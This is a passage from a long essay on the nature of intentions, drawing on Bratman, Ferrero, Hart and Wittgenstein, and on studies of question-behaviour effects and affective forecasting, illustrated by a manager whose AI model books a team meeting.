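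Suppose the manager has settled on the 14th and 15th. She has to find a venue for those dates, and she can ignore any that is free only on the 20th. She can also accept a dinner invitation for the 16th without knowing anything else about the meeting. Bratman argues that plans are useful in this way only if people keep their intentions consistent with each other and with their beliefs, and adopt the means they think necessary. People can meet both requirements without a complete plan. Having no venue yet is a fault only if the manager leaves it so late that she can't find one. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality requires people to fill in their plans over time, which makes sense only if it was acceptable for the plans to start with gaps.

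One reason to leave steps open is that planning takes effort. If the meeting involves ten details with three options each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, complete plans to compare. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) made limits on reasoning central to their design for a rational agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*.

Another reason to leave the venue open is that she will know more later. Suppose six or fourteen people will come, with equal probability, and the farmhouse is delightful for six but too small for fourteen. Using invented scores, the farmhouse is worth 10 for the small group and 0 for the large one, while the hotel is worth 6 for the small group and 7 for the large one. If she decides now, she should take the hotel, which averages 6.5 to the farmhouse's 5. If she waits for the numbers, she can choose the better venue for the group and get 10 or 7, an average of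 8.5. Waiting gains her 2 points, so she should leave the venue open unless the delay would lose her more than that.

While she waits, two similar sentences about her come apart:

- She intends that there be some venue that the team books.
- There is some venue that she intends the team to book.

A person can intend to book a venue without having a particular one in mind. An assistant that asks this person "Which venue do you have in mind?" has assumed, without noticing, that there is one.

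This result doesn't depend on accepting Bratman's theory. Donald Davidson identified an intention with an all-out judgement that an action is desirable, and the manager has made no such judgement about staying overnight. Some philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and she has no belief about where the team will sleep. Others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, say that a person who intends an action is already under way towards it, and the manager is under way towards a meeting but not an overnight one. These theories disagree even about whether intention is a mental state, but on each of them she intends the meeting and has no intention about whether the team stays overnight.

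### Intentions she isn't thinking about

The manager already intends some of what she left out of her instruction, so not every omission is a gap in her intentions. Two years ago, a colleague who uses a wheelchair couldn't get into a venue, and the manager resolved never to let that happen again. She wasn't thinking of this when she instructed the assistant, but she still has the intention, just as someone asleep can still intend to emigrate. Philosophers call this a dispositional intention, as opposed to one the person has in mind at the moment.

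This category does not include everything she might be disposed to say. Step-free access is an intention because she settled the matter and the decision still guides her. If she were looking through the listings herself, she would skip a venue with stairs before anyone asked about it. She has made no comparable decision about the overnight stay, so she has none to recall.

Other intentions are conditional. Last year she promised the team that if they ever stayed away overnight, they would have the evening free. So she intends to keep the evening free if they stay, although she has no intention about whether they will. Ferrero's *Conditional Intentions* (2009) distinguishes such an intention from a forecast. "If the hotel looks nice, I'll want to stay" may only predict that she will form an intention later. Her promise already binds her, and she would be at fault if she now agreed to give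 a speech to clients that night whether or not the team stayed away.

A conditional intention is also different from an intention to make an if-then statement true. Logicians usually count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Ferrero discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if the patient is still alive tomorrow. By the logicians' rule, she could carry out this intention by killing the patient. Ferrero argues that once the condition can no longer hold, the intention is moot and can no longer be carried out. So if the team goes home at night, the manager has neither kept nor broken her intention about the evening.

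Ferrero separates such restrictive conditions from preconditions, which have to hold for the action to be possible at all. In his notation, the manager might intend to

[PRE a room is available] (hold the meeting IF at least six people can come).

She has to accept the precondition, since she can't meet in a room that doesn't exist, but she chose the restriction. Ferrero thinks nearly all intentions have many conditions of both kinds, most of them unspoken. Hardly anyone who says "I'll hold a meeting on the 14th" means to hold it even after an earthquake. Often a person can confirm with a moment's thought that such an event would cancel the plan.

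In other cases she has to think harder, for example about whether a rail strike would make the meeting pointless or whether having half the team on a video call would be good enough. Ferrero allows that working this out is partly interpreting oneself, not just describing something that was already there. He represents the unlisted conditions with two placeholders, "feasible" and "advisable", which a person replaces with specific conditions when she needs to. He is willing to count even the conditions she has yet to work out as components of the intention, in an indirect sense. That seems too generous if she could reasonably go either way on the strike, because "if advisable" commits her to thinking again when trouble comes but doesn't include a decision about what to do in a strike.

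Gillessen, in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, rejects the hidden conditions, arguing that nothing supports them because even an unconditional intention licenses only limited inferences. On this view, the manager simply intends to hold the meeting, and a sensible person gives up such an intention after an earthquake. The disagreement can matter when someone else is carrying out the plan. An assistant that cancelled the booking after an earthquake would be following her plan if her intention contained a condition about earthquakes, but abandoning it on her behalf if it didn't. Few principals would care about the difference in an earthquake, but more might in a strike.

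### Two plans for one end

The philosopher Richard Holton introduced the term "partial intention" in 2008 for cases where someone pursues two competing ways of reaching one end. This is different from a partial plan. The abstract in Holton's *Bibliography* compares partial intention to partial belief, which means being less than sure.

In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer recounts Holton's main example. A man will lose his library privileges unless he returns or renews some overdue books today. The best plan is to drop them off after a seminar, but he knows he tends to cycle straight home, lost in thought. He could also renew them online, using his laptop and a password he keeps at home. So he takes both the books and the laptop to the seminar. He would be foolish to leave either behind, but he can't both return the books and renew them. Holton concludes that he partially intends each.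 On Holton's account, an intention is partial if the person also has an alternative intention designed to achieve the same end.

Archer objects that this definition describes the situation without saying what kind of attitude a partial intention is. He also considers whether the man just has an ordinary conditional intention to return the books and, if he fails, to renew them. Archer rejects this because "if not returned, then renewed" is logically equivalent to "returned or renewed". Returning the books would satisfy that, so the man would have no need for the laptop. But this simpler explanation is more plausible than Archer allows, because the equivalence holds only for the logicians' if-then statement. Ferrero's nurse example gives us reason to reject that as an account of conditional intentions. On Ferrero's account, someone who intends to renew the books if he forgets to return them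 must stay ready to renew them, and so must carry the laptop.

Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, proposes an alternative to Holton's partial intentions. He describes someone who will go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria and doesn't yet know which is better. For now, this traveller intends to keep both trips possible. By contrast, someone who is offered two cookies and doesn't care which one they get has no reason to keep both options open.

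The manager could be in either position. If a hotel has two identical meeting rooms, she intends to have one or the other, and the assistant can pick. But suppose she has provisionally booked both the farmhouse and the hotel until Friday, when she will know how many people are coming. If the assistant cancels the farmhouse on Wednesday because the hotel would do, she still has a good venue, but the assistant has gone against what she intends. Holton, Archer and Ferrero would describe her state of mind differently, but on all their accounts she has reason to keep both bookings.

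### What the end requires

A two-day meeting needs a room that holds the whole team. The manager may never have thought about the room's size, but her goal implies this requirement, so it would be unreasonable for the assistant to treat it as an open question.

Implication of this kind is weaker than it looks. Write E for the end and M for a necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bratman came to accept a version of means-end coherence which says that it is irrational to have this combination:

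intend E, believe that M is necessary for E, and not intend M.

A person who believes that an end requires some means can either intend the means or give up the end. If the only room large enough costs half the annual budget, the manager may decide not to hold the meeting. The assistant would be wrong to infer that she intended to spend the money just because she intended to hold the meeting. It can safely treat a requirement as settled if it gives her no reason to reconsider the end, as with the need for enough chairs.

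Bratman distinguishes the effects of a plan that a person intends from those she only expects. The manager may go ahead with the meeting knowing that it will make a colleague miss choir practice, without intending that effect. If the practice moved to another day, she would be glad, and she wouldn't think any part of her plan had failed.

### The dice and the toy car

In a note printed at the foot of a page in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes an order that seems to exclude something the speaker never thought of. Someone says, "Show the children a game." The other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had in mind that dice were excluded when he gave the order.

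The natural answer is no, but the protest is still fair. In the *Brown Book*, dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein raises a similar puzzle about the order "Bring me a brick". We may want to say that the speaker means four separate words because he uses the sentence in contrast with others, such as "Take these two bricks away". Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must then have thought of those other sentences while speaking, or shortly before or after. It would be strange if he had to, because what he means depends on what he can do with the language, and he needn't rehearse that each time he speaks.

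The dice case seems to show that a person can have a definite intention about something that has never crossed their mind, so perhaps the manager already has one about the overnight stay. But the speaker's protest is fair because he presumably already believed that adults shouldn't teach small children to gamble, and applying that belief to dice takes no further decision. Suppose instead that the other person had taught the children chess, and the speaker said, "I didn't mean that sort of game. I wanted them to run around." If he had been hoping to tire them out before bedtime, he is reporting what he meant. If he thought of running around only when he saw the chessboard, he is making a new request and presenting it as his original one.

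In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against vehicles in a park to illustrate how people can have no settled view about a case. The rule's makers have ordinary cars and buses in mind, and have decided that peace in the park is worth excluding them. But they have never considered whether to give up a little peace so that a child can enjoy an electric toy car. Hart called this "relative indeterminacy of aim", and thought it arose partly because people can't foresee every combination of circumstances. When the makers do face the case and choose between the interests at stake, they make their original aim more definite rather than discovering that it covered toy cars all along.

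According to the abstract of a 2010 paper in Holton's *Bibliography*, Hart held that legal rules bind people even though nobody can list all their exceptions. The manager's instruction binds the assistant in the same way, so it can't book a venue for the wrong month just because she left some things undecided.

Hart had already used the park example in a lecture published in 1958. In a reply that appeared with it, Lon Fuller argued that we can't apply a rule, even in cases that look easy, without asking what it is for. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that the rule should keep it out. He also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with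 a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. The rule seems to be aimed at the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

Fuller is right about much that principals leave unsaid. If the manager wants the team to plan next year's work, the assistant can rule out a room beside a rehearsing brass band without asking her. But a purpose can settle a case only as far as the purpose itself is settled. The toy car is hard because peace and children's enjoyment are both purposes of a park, and nobody has ranked them. Similarly, an overnight stay would help the team by giving them an evening together, and going home would help the parents, but the manager's purpose in calling the meeting doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

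### What she would have said

Elsewhere in the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein offers another way to understand what someone already meant. A teacher has told a pupil to keep adding 2, and insists that he already knew the pupil should write 1002 after 1000. The teacher need not have thought of that step. Wittgenstein suggests he means something like "if someone had asked me at the time, I would have said 1002". He compares this to the claim that if a man had fallen into the water, one would have jumped in after him.

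This suggests a simple proposal for everything the manager left out, that her intention is whatever she would have said if asked. It works well for the teacher, who would have given the same answer to any intelligible version of the question. But the experiments on wording and order found that people's answers to other questions can depend on how someone asks. In the earlier example of her mixed considerations, the manager leaned towards staying after a question about the team's evening, and against it after one about cost and getting away. Nobody asked her either question before she gave her instruction, so it is unclear whether she would have said yes.

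The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard accounts of such conditionals in 1968 and 1973. Roughly, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is about the possible situations where A happens and everything else is as similar as it can be to what actually happened. Suppose that a situation with the question about the team's evening is exactly as similar to the actual one as a situation with the question about cost and getting away. Stalnaker and Lewis treat the tie differently:

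| Claim | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| If asked, she would have said yes | False | Neither true nor false |
| If asked, she would have said no | False | Neither true nor false |
| Either she would have said yes, or she would have said no | False | True |

Lewis requires B to hold in all the most similar situations. She says yes in only one of the two, so "she would have said yes" and "she would have said no" are both false. It is true only that she *might* have said either. Stalnaker's theory selects a single most similar situation. When several are equally good candidates, he counts a conditional as true if it is true whichever one we select, false if it is false whichever one we select, and neither otherwise. She says yes or she says no whichever one we select, so the last claim in the table is true.

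On Stalnaker's view, "one or the other" is true even though neither one is true, so that last claim doesn't mean she had a hidden answer that the assistant failed to find. If her intention is whatever she would have said, then on either theory, she has neither an intention to stay nor an intention not to.

One of the two situations may be more similar to the actual one, because the assistant's software may make it far more likely to mention the evening together than the cost. "If asked, she would have said yes" could then be true. But if that were enough to settle what she intended, a software update could reverse her intention about the meeting while she slept. Facts about the assistant can help predict what she would say to it, but her intention can't consist in them.

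The proposal also fails when the wording makes no difference. If anyone had offered the manager a free week in a castle for the whole team, she would have accepted, however they put it. That is a counterfactual want, not an intention. She has made no plans to take the team to a castle and wouldn't be changing her mind if she booked a room in town. She may also have an intention that she wouldn't report. For example, she may firmly intend to avoid the hotel where her former husband works but, if asked about it, say only that it is too far from the station.

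Defenders of the proposal can reply that these questions were poor. We shouldn't judge an intention by the answer to a slanted question, just as we don't judge a coat's colour by how it looks under a red lamp. On this reply, the manager's intention depends on what she would have said under ideal conditions, when she was calm and informed, had time to think, and faced a question that favoured neither answer. This is the best version of the proposal. It discounts the answer she would have given just after her childcare fell through, and it explains why we trust the teacher's "1002".

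It is hard to say what makes the conditions ideal. We can't define them as the conditions under which she would report her true intention, because they are supposed to identify that intention. If we define them by general standards of fairness, several conversations may meet those standards. A balanced question about staying overnight mentions both the evening together and the colleagues with children, but it has to mention one of them first. If she would say yes after one balanced conversation and no after another, the conditions again give us no reason to favour either answer. Looking at coats in ordinary daylight is at least an established practice, but nobody has established which of two fair questions is the standard one for finding out whether a manager wants to stay at a hotel.

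Imagining ideal conditions can also change the question. A calm manager who has had time to talk to every parent on the team knows things that the actual manager doesn't. Her answer might be excellent advice, but the actual manager has not made that decision. Herd's good employee, who is sure that the boss deep down wants a holiday, still asks before clearing the calendar. Even if every fair conversation would end with the same answer, so that the assistant could reliably predict the actual manager's decision, she would still have to make it.

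### Sorting the unspoken details

A detail the manager left out of her instruction is a real intention if she had already settled it and still stands by it, whether or not she was thinking of it. It is implied if it follows from what she has settled without a further choice that she could reasonably make either way. Otherwise it is open, even if her answer would be easy to guess.

| Unspoken detail | What she had before any question | Status |
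|---|---|---|
| Step-free access | A resolution that she still acts on | Real intention |
| A free evening, if the team stays over | A promise to the team | Real intention, with a condition |
| Keeping both provisional bookings until Friday | A decision to wait for the numbers | Real intention about both venues; the choice between them is open |
| Spending no more than company rules allow | A rule that she has followed for years | Real intention; the exact price below the limit is open |
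| A room that holds everyone | The intention to meet as a team | Implied |
| No brass band next door | The purpose of the meeting | Implied |
| Which town | Only that everyone can reach it by train | Open |
| A view of the lake | She would say yes to any fair question | Open, but predictable |
| Whether to stay overnight | Reasons on both sides that she has never weighed | Open |

People can leave the same detail out of an instruction for different reasons. Another manager might have decided a month ago that her team would stay overnight and forgotten to say so. Her instruction could match this one word for word, but an assistant that booked a room in town would be going against her intention. For the manager in the example, a room in town and a hotel both fit everything she has decided. If the assistant books either one without asking and tells her that this is what she intended for the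 night, it is mistaken.

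## Does being asked create the intention?

If the assistant asks the manager whether the team will stay overnight and she says yes, she has an intention that she lacked a minute earlier. Nobody can tell from her case alone whether she would have formed it without being asked. But researchers can ask some people about their plans and not others, then compare what the two groups do. Psychologists call the difference the question-behaviour effect, or the mere-measurement effect when the question comes from a survey.

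### Volunteers, voters and car buyers

Steven Sherman reported an early experiment of this kind in 1980. He asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When they later received the request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes this result and Sherman's term for it, "self-erasing" errors. The predicted rate was far above the rate at which people agreed without predicting, but making a prediction brought people's behaviour closer to it.

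Sherman's result is a problem for the proposal that a person's intention is whatever she would have said if asked. His participants predicted how they would answer a request, and the other group's answers suggest that most who predicted a yes would have said no the day before. If the assistant asks, "Would you agree to an overnight stay if I found a good hotel?", the manager's yes may be a poor guide to what she would have said and still make her more likely to agree later.

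Greenwald and colleagues tried the technique by telephone on the eve of the 1984 presidential election. They asked 32 students whether they expected to vote, pressed anyone who hesitated, and had them give their most important reason. All 32 said they would vote. Excluding a few whose claims couldn't be checked in the county records, 87% voted, compared with 62% of students who were asked only factual questions about the polling station. The experiment involved 60 people, and the difference was no longer significant under a stricter version of the test. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a gap of about 10 percentage points, which was not significant either.

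*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) compared the later purchases of people who had and had not answered survey questions about their buying plans, and found that answering raised purchase rates. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) examined which cars people bought. Car owners who had answered a question about their buying plans were more likely to buy their current brand again, and their purchases matched their opinions of the brands more closely. First-time buyers who had answered were more likely to buy brands with large market shares.

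Comparing car owners with people who have never owned a car provides some of the most useful evidence on whether questions create intentions or strengthen them. A question about buying a car may remind an owner of her opinions about the one she has. Someone who has never owned a car has less to recall, so the question may bring to mind the makes she sees most often.

### Why would a question change what people do?

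The car study fits the explanation that questions work by making an existing attitude easier to recall. Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards or predictions. A person who has just said she will give blood may give it partly to avoid that discomfort.

In 1988, Jack Feldman and John Lynch proposed a more radical explanation, called self-generated validity. They argued that a survey can lead people to construct an intention they didn't have before, and that this intention may then guide what they do. The survey then seems accurate, although it helped produce the intention it measured.

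To estimate how much this matters, we need to know how well intentions predict purchases among people whom nobody has asked. In 2005, Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz used data on customers of a French online grocer and American buyers of cars and computers to estimate what consumers similar to those surveyed would have said if asked. In a summary for the trade site MarketingProfs, they reported that the correlation between these predicted intentions and purchases was 58% greater among people who had taken the survey. At the grocer, each extra point on a five-point scale of intention was associated with €52.71 more profit per customer among those surveyed and €23.95 more among the rest. So a little over half of the difference in profit between keen and reluctant customers appeared only when they had been surveyed.

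The assistant therefore can't treat the manager's later behaviour as independent confirmation of her answer, even when she acts for herself. The smaller figure is also some evidence that the survey didn't create everything it measured. Customers who weren't surveyed still bought more when their profile suggested a stronger intention, though the profile may reflect a habit of buying groceries rather than a decision to buy them.

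Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, looked for signs of these mechanisms in 116 published tests of the effect. If dissonance caused the effect, it should be larger where going back on one's word would be more uncomfortable, but it wasn't. Their index of how strongly a question would activate favourable attitudes was related to the effect, but it explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies. This isn't a strong test, because the researchers had to estimate the attitudes and discomfort of participants in other people's studies. Still, nobody can yet say with much confidence why the effect occurs when it does.

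### Planning the trip to the polling station

A question can also make people work out the details. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls the result an implementation intention, a link between a situation and an action such as "when I leave work, I'll go and vote". It fills in what the last section called a partial plan.

Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, tested planning questions in an experiment with 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Most were in a control group that received no call. Callers gave one group a standard reminder to vote. They gave a second group the reminder and also asked whether they intended to vote. With a third group, they did both and then asked what time people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Nickerson and Rogers then checked official turnout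 records.

Across all households, the planning questions raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among people the callers reached. Asking only about the intention raised it by 2.0 points, which was at best marginally significant. The results differed sharply by household:

| | One eligible voter at home | Two or three |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | −0.7 points | +0.3 points |
| Reminder and intention question | +1.1 points | +3.0 points |
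| Reminder, intention question and planning questions | +9.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Didn't know what time they would vote | 22.4% | 18.0% |

Only the 9.1-point increase was clearly different from zero. That estimate is corrected for unanswered calls. Turnout in the whole group assigned to planning questions was 2.0 points higher than in the control group, but callers reached only 22.1% of that group, and 2.0 divided by 0.221 is about 9.

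Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters tend to talk about the election and make a plan without being asked, so the questions add little. The last row of the table supports this, and answers to the other two planning questions showed a similar gap. But the gap looks too small to explain the result. If the questions helped only people who didn't know what time they would vote, they must have got about 41% of those people to the polls to raise turnout by 9.1 points in single-voter households (9.1 divided by 22.4). The same rate in the larger households would give 41% of 18.0, or a rise of about 7 points. The estimate was −1.5, with a standard error of 2.4.

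The explanation could still hold if many people who named a time had made it up during the call. "Don't know" answers would then greatly understate how many people had no plan, especially among those living alone. This is plausible, since people readily give opinions on laws that don't exist, but the experiment can't confirm it. Nickerson and Rogers also hadn't predicted the difference between households, so their result is better as a reason to test whether planning questions work mainly on people without plans than as evidence that they do.

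Even if that explanation is right, the callers didn't persuade anyone that voting was worthwhile. Someone who already meant to vote and chose five o'clock during the call formed a new intention only about the time. Most of the assistant's questions for the manager are similar, since she has decided on the meeting but not the arrangements.

### Stating an impression and making a choice

A question may affect people even when answering it involves no prediction or planning. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, showed participants two invented adverts, one with a pleasant image and one with an unpleasant image, or with both images together. Participants always rated the second advert, but sometimes they rated the first and sometimes they only looked at it. The adverts came in the same order either way, so an ordinary order effect couldn't explain any difference.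 In all three experiments, rating the first advert changed how people rated the second, and the change depended on whether the pleasant or the unpleasant image had come first.

White and colleagues had predicted this from the quantum models of judgement described earlier, in which someone with mixed feelings is in neither a positive nor a negative state until she answers. The finding doesn't require that theory, because stopping to rate an advert may also make people think about it differently. It also doesn't show that an interim rating would change what someone buys. But an assistant that asks "What did you think of the farmhouse?" before showing the manager the hotel may get a different opinion of the hotel than if it had shown her both without asking.

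Choosing may have a stronger effect than rating. In an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956, people rated household goods, chose between two, and rated them again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. For decades, psychologists took this pattern as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that the pattern would appear even if preferences never changed. Suppose the manager likes the farmhouse at 7 out of 10 and the hotel at 5, but her ratings are a little unreliable and she happens to give both a 6. Asked to choose, she takes the farmhouse because she likes it better. When she rates them again, her answers are likely to be nearer 7 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to about 2, although her choice only revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed. Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate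 the items twice before choosing. The gap still widened in favour of the item they later picked, and a choice they hadn't yet made can't have caused that.

In the same year, Tali Sharot and colleagues found a way to avoid the criticism. As White and colleagues describe it, participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between two of them blind, in what they believed was a study of subliminal decisions. They learned which one they had picked only afterwards. A blind choice can't reveal a preference, yet their ratings still shifted, and they didn't shift when a computer chose for them. In the choice blindness experiments, people who accepted a face they hadn't picked also tended to favour it later. Choosing can therefore change a preference, but much of the older evidence can't be used to measure the size of the change.

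### What the larger trials found

The self-prediction result for voting has not held up well. In 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated Greenwald's voting experiment with the same procedure and nearly ten times as many people, but did not find the effect. Nickerson and Rogers's marginal effect of 2.0 points is also far smaller than the original difference of about 25.

Reviews that pool many studies find a small average effect, which shrinks as the methods get stricter. The last column below uses a standard conversion to show roughly how many people in 100 would act after a question if 50 would have acted without one.

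| Evidence | Effect size | People in 100 who act |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 116 tests | 0.24 | 61 |
| The same tests, adjusted for studies that seem to be missing | 0.15 | 57 |
| Miles and colleagues, 43 health trials | 0.06 | 53 |
| The six of those trials with a preregistered plan | −0.02 | 49 |

Wood and colleagues found too many small studies with large effects, a common sign that journals have published successes and left out failures. A separate review of 96 studies by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, estimated the effect at 0.14. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, by Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), also found signs of publication bias. Its six preregistered trials offer the best protection against that bias because the researchers recorded their plans before they knew the results. Those trials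 covered about 59,000 people, and the uncertainty range around their average effect was −0.07 to 0.04.

Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, though small and inconsistent. The preregistered average should be read cautiously because about three quarters of the people in those trials took part in two Scottish studies, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, whose questionnaires also asked how much people would regret not acting. In Wood and colleagues' review, studies with regret questions had an average effect of only 0.08, perhaps because people found such questions manipulative.

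The kind of question may matter too. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict their behaviour, and 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero, when they asked what people intended. But all the studies of intention questions took place outside the laboratory, mostly with long delays, and both features were associated with smaller effects. The review also excluded planning prompts like the ones in Pennsylvania.

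### Creating an intention or strengthening one

None of these experiments observed an intention forming. To show that someone had no intention before being asked, researchers would have had to ask them, and asking was the treatment they were testing. Higher turnout could come from people who had already decided to vote and needed a reminder, or from people who decided during the phone call.

Sherman's study is the best evidence that a question can create an intention. So few people agreed to collect money without a prior question that most of the 31% who agreed after one almost certainly weren't already planning to. They may always have valued helping cancer patients without intending to collect money. But Sherman's result concerns what people agreed to do, and later attempts to get such large effects on voting have failed. The results for car owners and for voters who chose a time fit better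 with a question strengthening an existing preference or intention, because the car owners probably already had a brand they liked and the voters probably already meant to vote.

An average close to zero could also result from changes in opposite directions. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz found that the survey increased purchases among people with positive intentions, and Wood and colleagues mention studies in which questions made people with negative attitudes less likely to act. If a question turned ten undecided people in 100 towards staying overnight and ten away from it, the average would not change, but twenty people would have decided differently.

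So a plain question about a goal probably does little to change the behaviour of someone who has already settled on it. The assistant is unlikely to talk the manager into holding a meeting by asking whether she means to hold one. The trials are less reassuring about the overnight stay, because they measured only whether people went on to vote, buy something or turn up for screening. Many participants may have formed an intention when they answered and lost it before they could act. Wood and colleagues found that the effect weakened as the delay grew. It averaged 0.38 in the laboratory, where most studies measured behaviour straight away, and 0.17 elsewhere, though the laboratory participants may also have felt more pressure to keep their word with an experimenter nearby. But the manager's assistant can book the hotel within seconds of her answer, so an intention that would have faded by the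 evening can still commit the whole team.

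## Will people still want later what they say they want now?

On a hot Monday, the manager tells her assistant that she wants dinner outdoors on the first evening of the meeting. Three weeks later, she is shivering on a terrace and wishes she had asked for a table inside. She may have misreported what she wanted on Monday, perhaps because the assistant's question made her think only of the view. Or she may have reported it accurately but wrongly predicted what she would want that evening.

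A better question can correct a principal's misreport of what she wants now, but it helps less if she mispredicts what she will want later. Even a perfect report of what she wants today doesn't tell the assistant how she will feel in three weeks. Most instructions involve some prediction, since the principal asks now for something she will live with later. Although general values stay fairly steady over the years, a person can value comfort all her life and still misjudge what will be comfortable.

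### Life after a tenure decision

Psychologists call predictions about one's own feelings affective forecasts. People rarely get wrong whether an experience will feel good or bad. Almost everyone knows, for example, that a weekend in Paris will be nicer than gallbladder surgery. They are worse at predicting the strength and duration of their feelings. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) distinguishes intensity bias, which is overestimating how strong a feeling will be, from durability bias, which is overestimating how long it will last. Psychologists often call both the impact bias.

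The best-known evidence comes from *Immune Neglect* (1998), in which Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be in the years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. They compared these forecasts with the happiness of 67 people who had already been through the tenure decision there. Everyone rated happiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

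| Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Got tenure, next five years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get it, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Failed to get it, next five years | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for years, but people who had recently been denied it were 1.3 points happier than the professors had predicted. That figure comes from only seven people, who may also have cared less about tenure than their colleagues and been denied it partly for that reason.

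To avoid this problem, Gilbert and colleagues questioned the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, predicted that their happiness a month later would be 4.07, but it turned out to be 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, George Bush, although he hadn't yet taken office. The researchers could reach only 25 of the 57 voters for the second interview.

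They explain such results by a "psychological immune system", meaning the many ways in which people reinterpret bad news until it hurts less. People don't foresee that they will do this, so they expect the hurt to last. If this explanation is right, a manager who can't bear to lose the farmhouse will probably soon find reasons to like the hotel.

### Did the question produce the bias?

Researchers in this field typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". After the event, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people misunderstand the first question. People who have just imagined losing an election may think the researcher is asking how they will feel about the loss.

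The team tested this on 394 students before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in 2008. Both sides had overestimated their reactions when the later question was about happiness in general. When it was about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. In a separate experiment, 75% to 81% of people asked about their happiness in general said they had taken the question to be about the election.

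Students who got a lower exam grade than they expected showed the same pattern. Before the exam, some answered the usual general question. Others first said how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clearer that the general question was about something else. These are their average scores on a scale from 1 to 9:

| What the students predicted | Prediction | Later report |
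|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general, asked in the usual way | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| Happiness in general, after the clarifying questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Happiness about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

Clarifying the question reduced the error by two thirds. Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked after a delay, the average overestimate was large (0.80) for general feelings and smaller (0.37) for feelings about the event. It was close to zero when they asked about those feelings straight after the event.

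In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert accused the team of leaving out contrary studies, using a faulty classification, miscoding results, and merging experimental conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They recalculated the 0.37 as 0.53, and the figure near zero as 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies. Gilbert's team had already answered part of the team's objection in 1998, arguing that someone who forgets that other things will fill her mind in a month has made a real mistake about her future happiness, however the researcher words the question.

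Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding and added an experiment. People predicted how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. Their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. People who read the article reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, which was not significantly different, but only 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. The same forecast can therefore look accurate or much too high, depending on when the researcher measures the feeling.

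Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, and the experiments are good evidence that misunderstanding inflates the error. They are weaker evidence about how well individuals know their own future feelings. Predictions and later feelings about Obama's victory had a correlation of 0.89, but that figure combines his supporters with McCain's, and anyone could have guessed that Obama's supporters would be happier. For feelings about the exam grade, the correlation was only 0.31. Many students guessed too high or too low, but their errors cancelled out on average, which an assistant with one principal can't rely on.

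### A formula for projecting today's tastes

The terrace dinner involves a more specific mistake. The manager knew on Monday that evenings are cooler than afternoons, but she was hot at the time and didn't allow enough for the difference. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that this is typical. People usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. The three economists call this projection bias, and they express it with utility, a number for how much someone gets out of something:

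predicted utility = (1 − *a*) × utility in the future state + *a* × utility in the present state

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and at 1, she assumes they will be the same as they are now.

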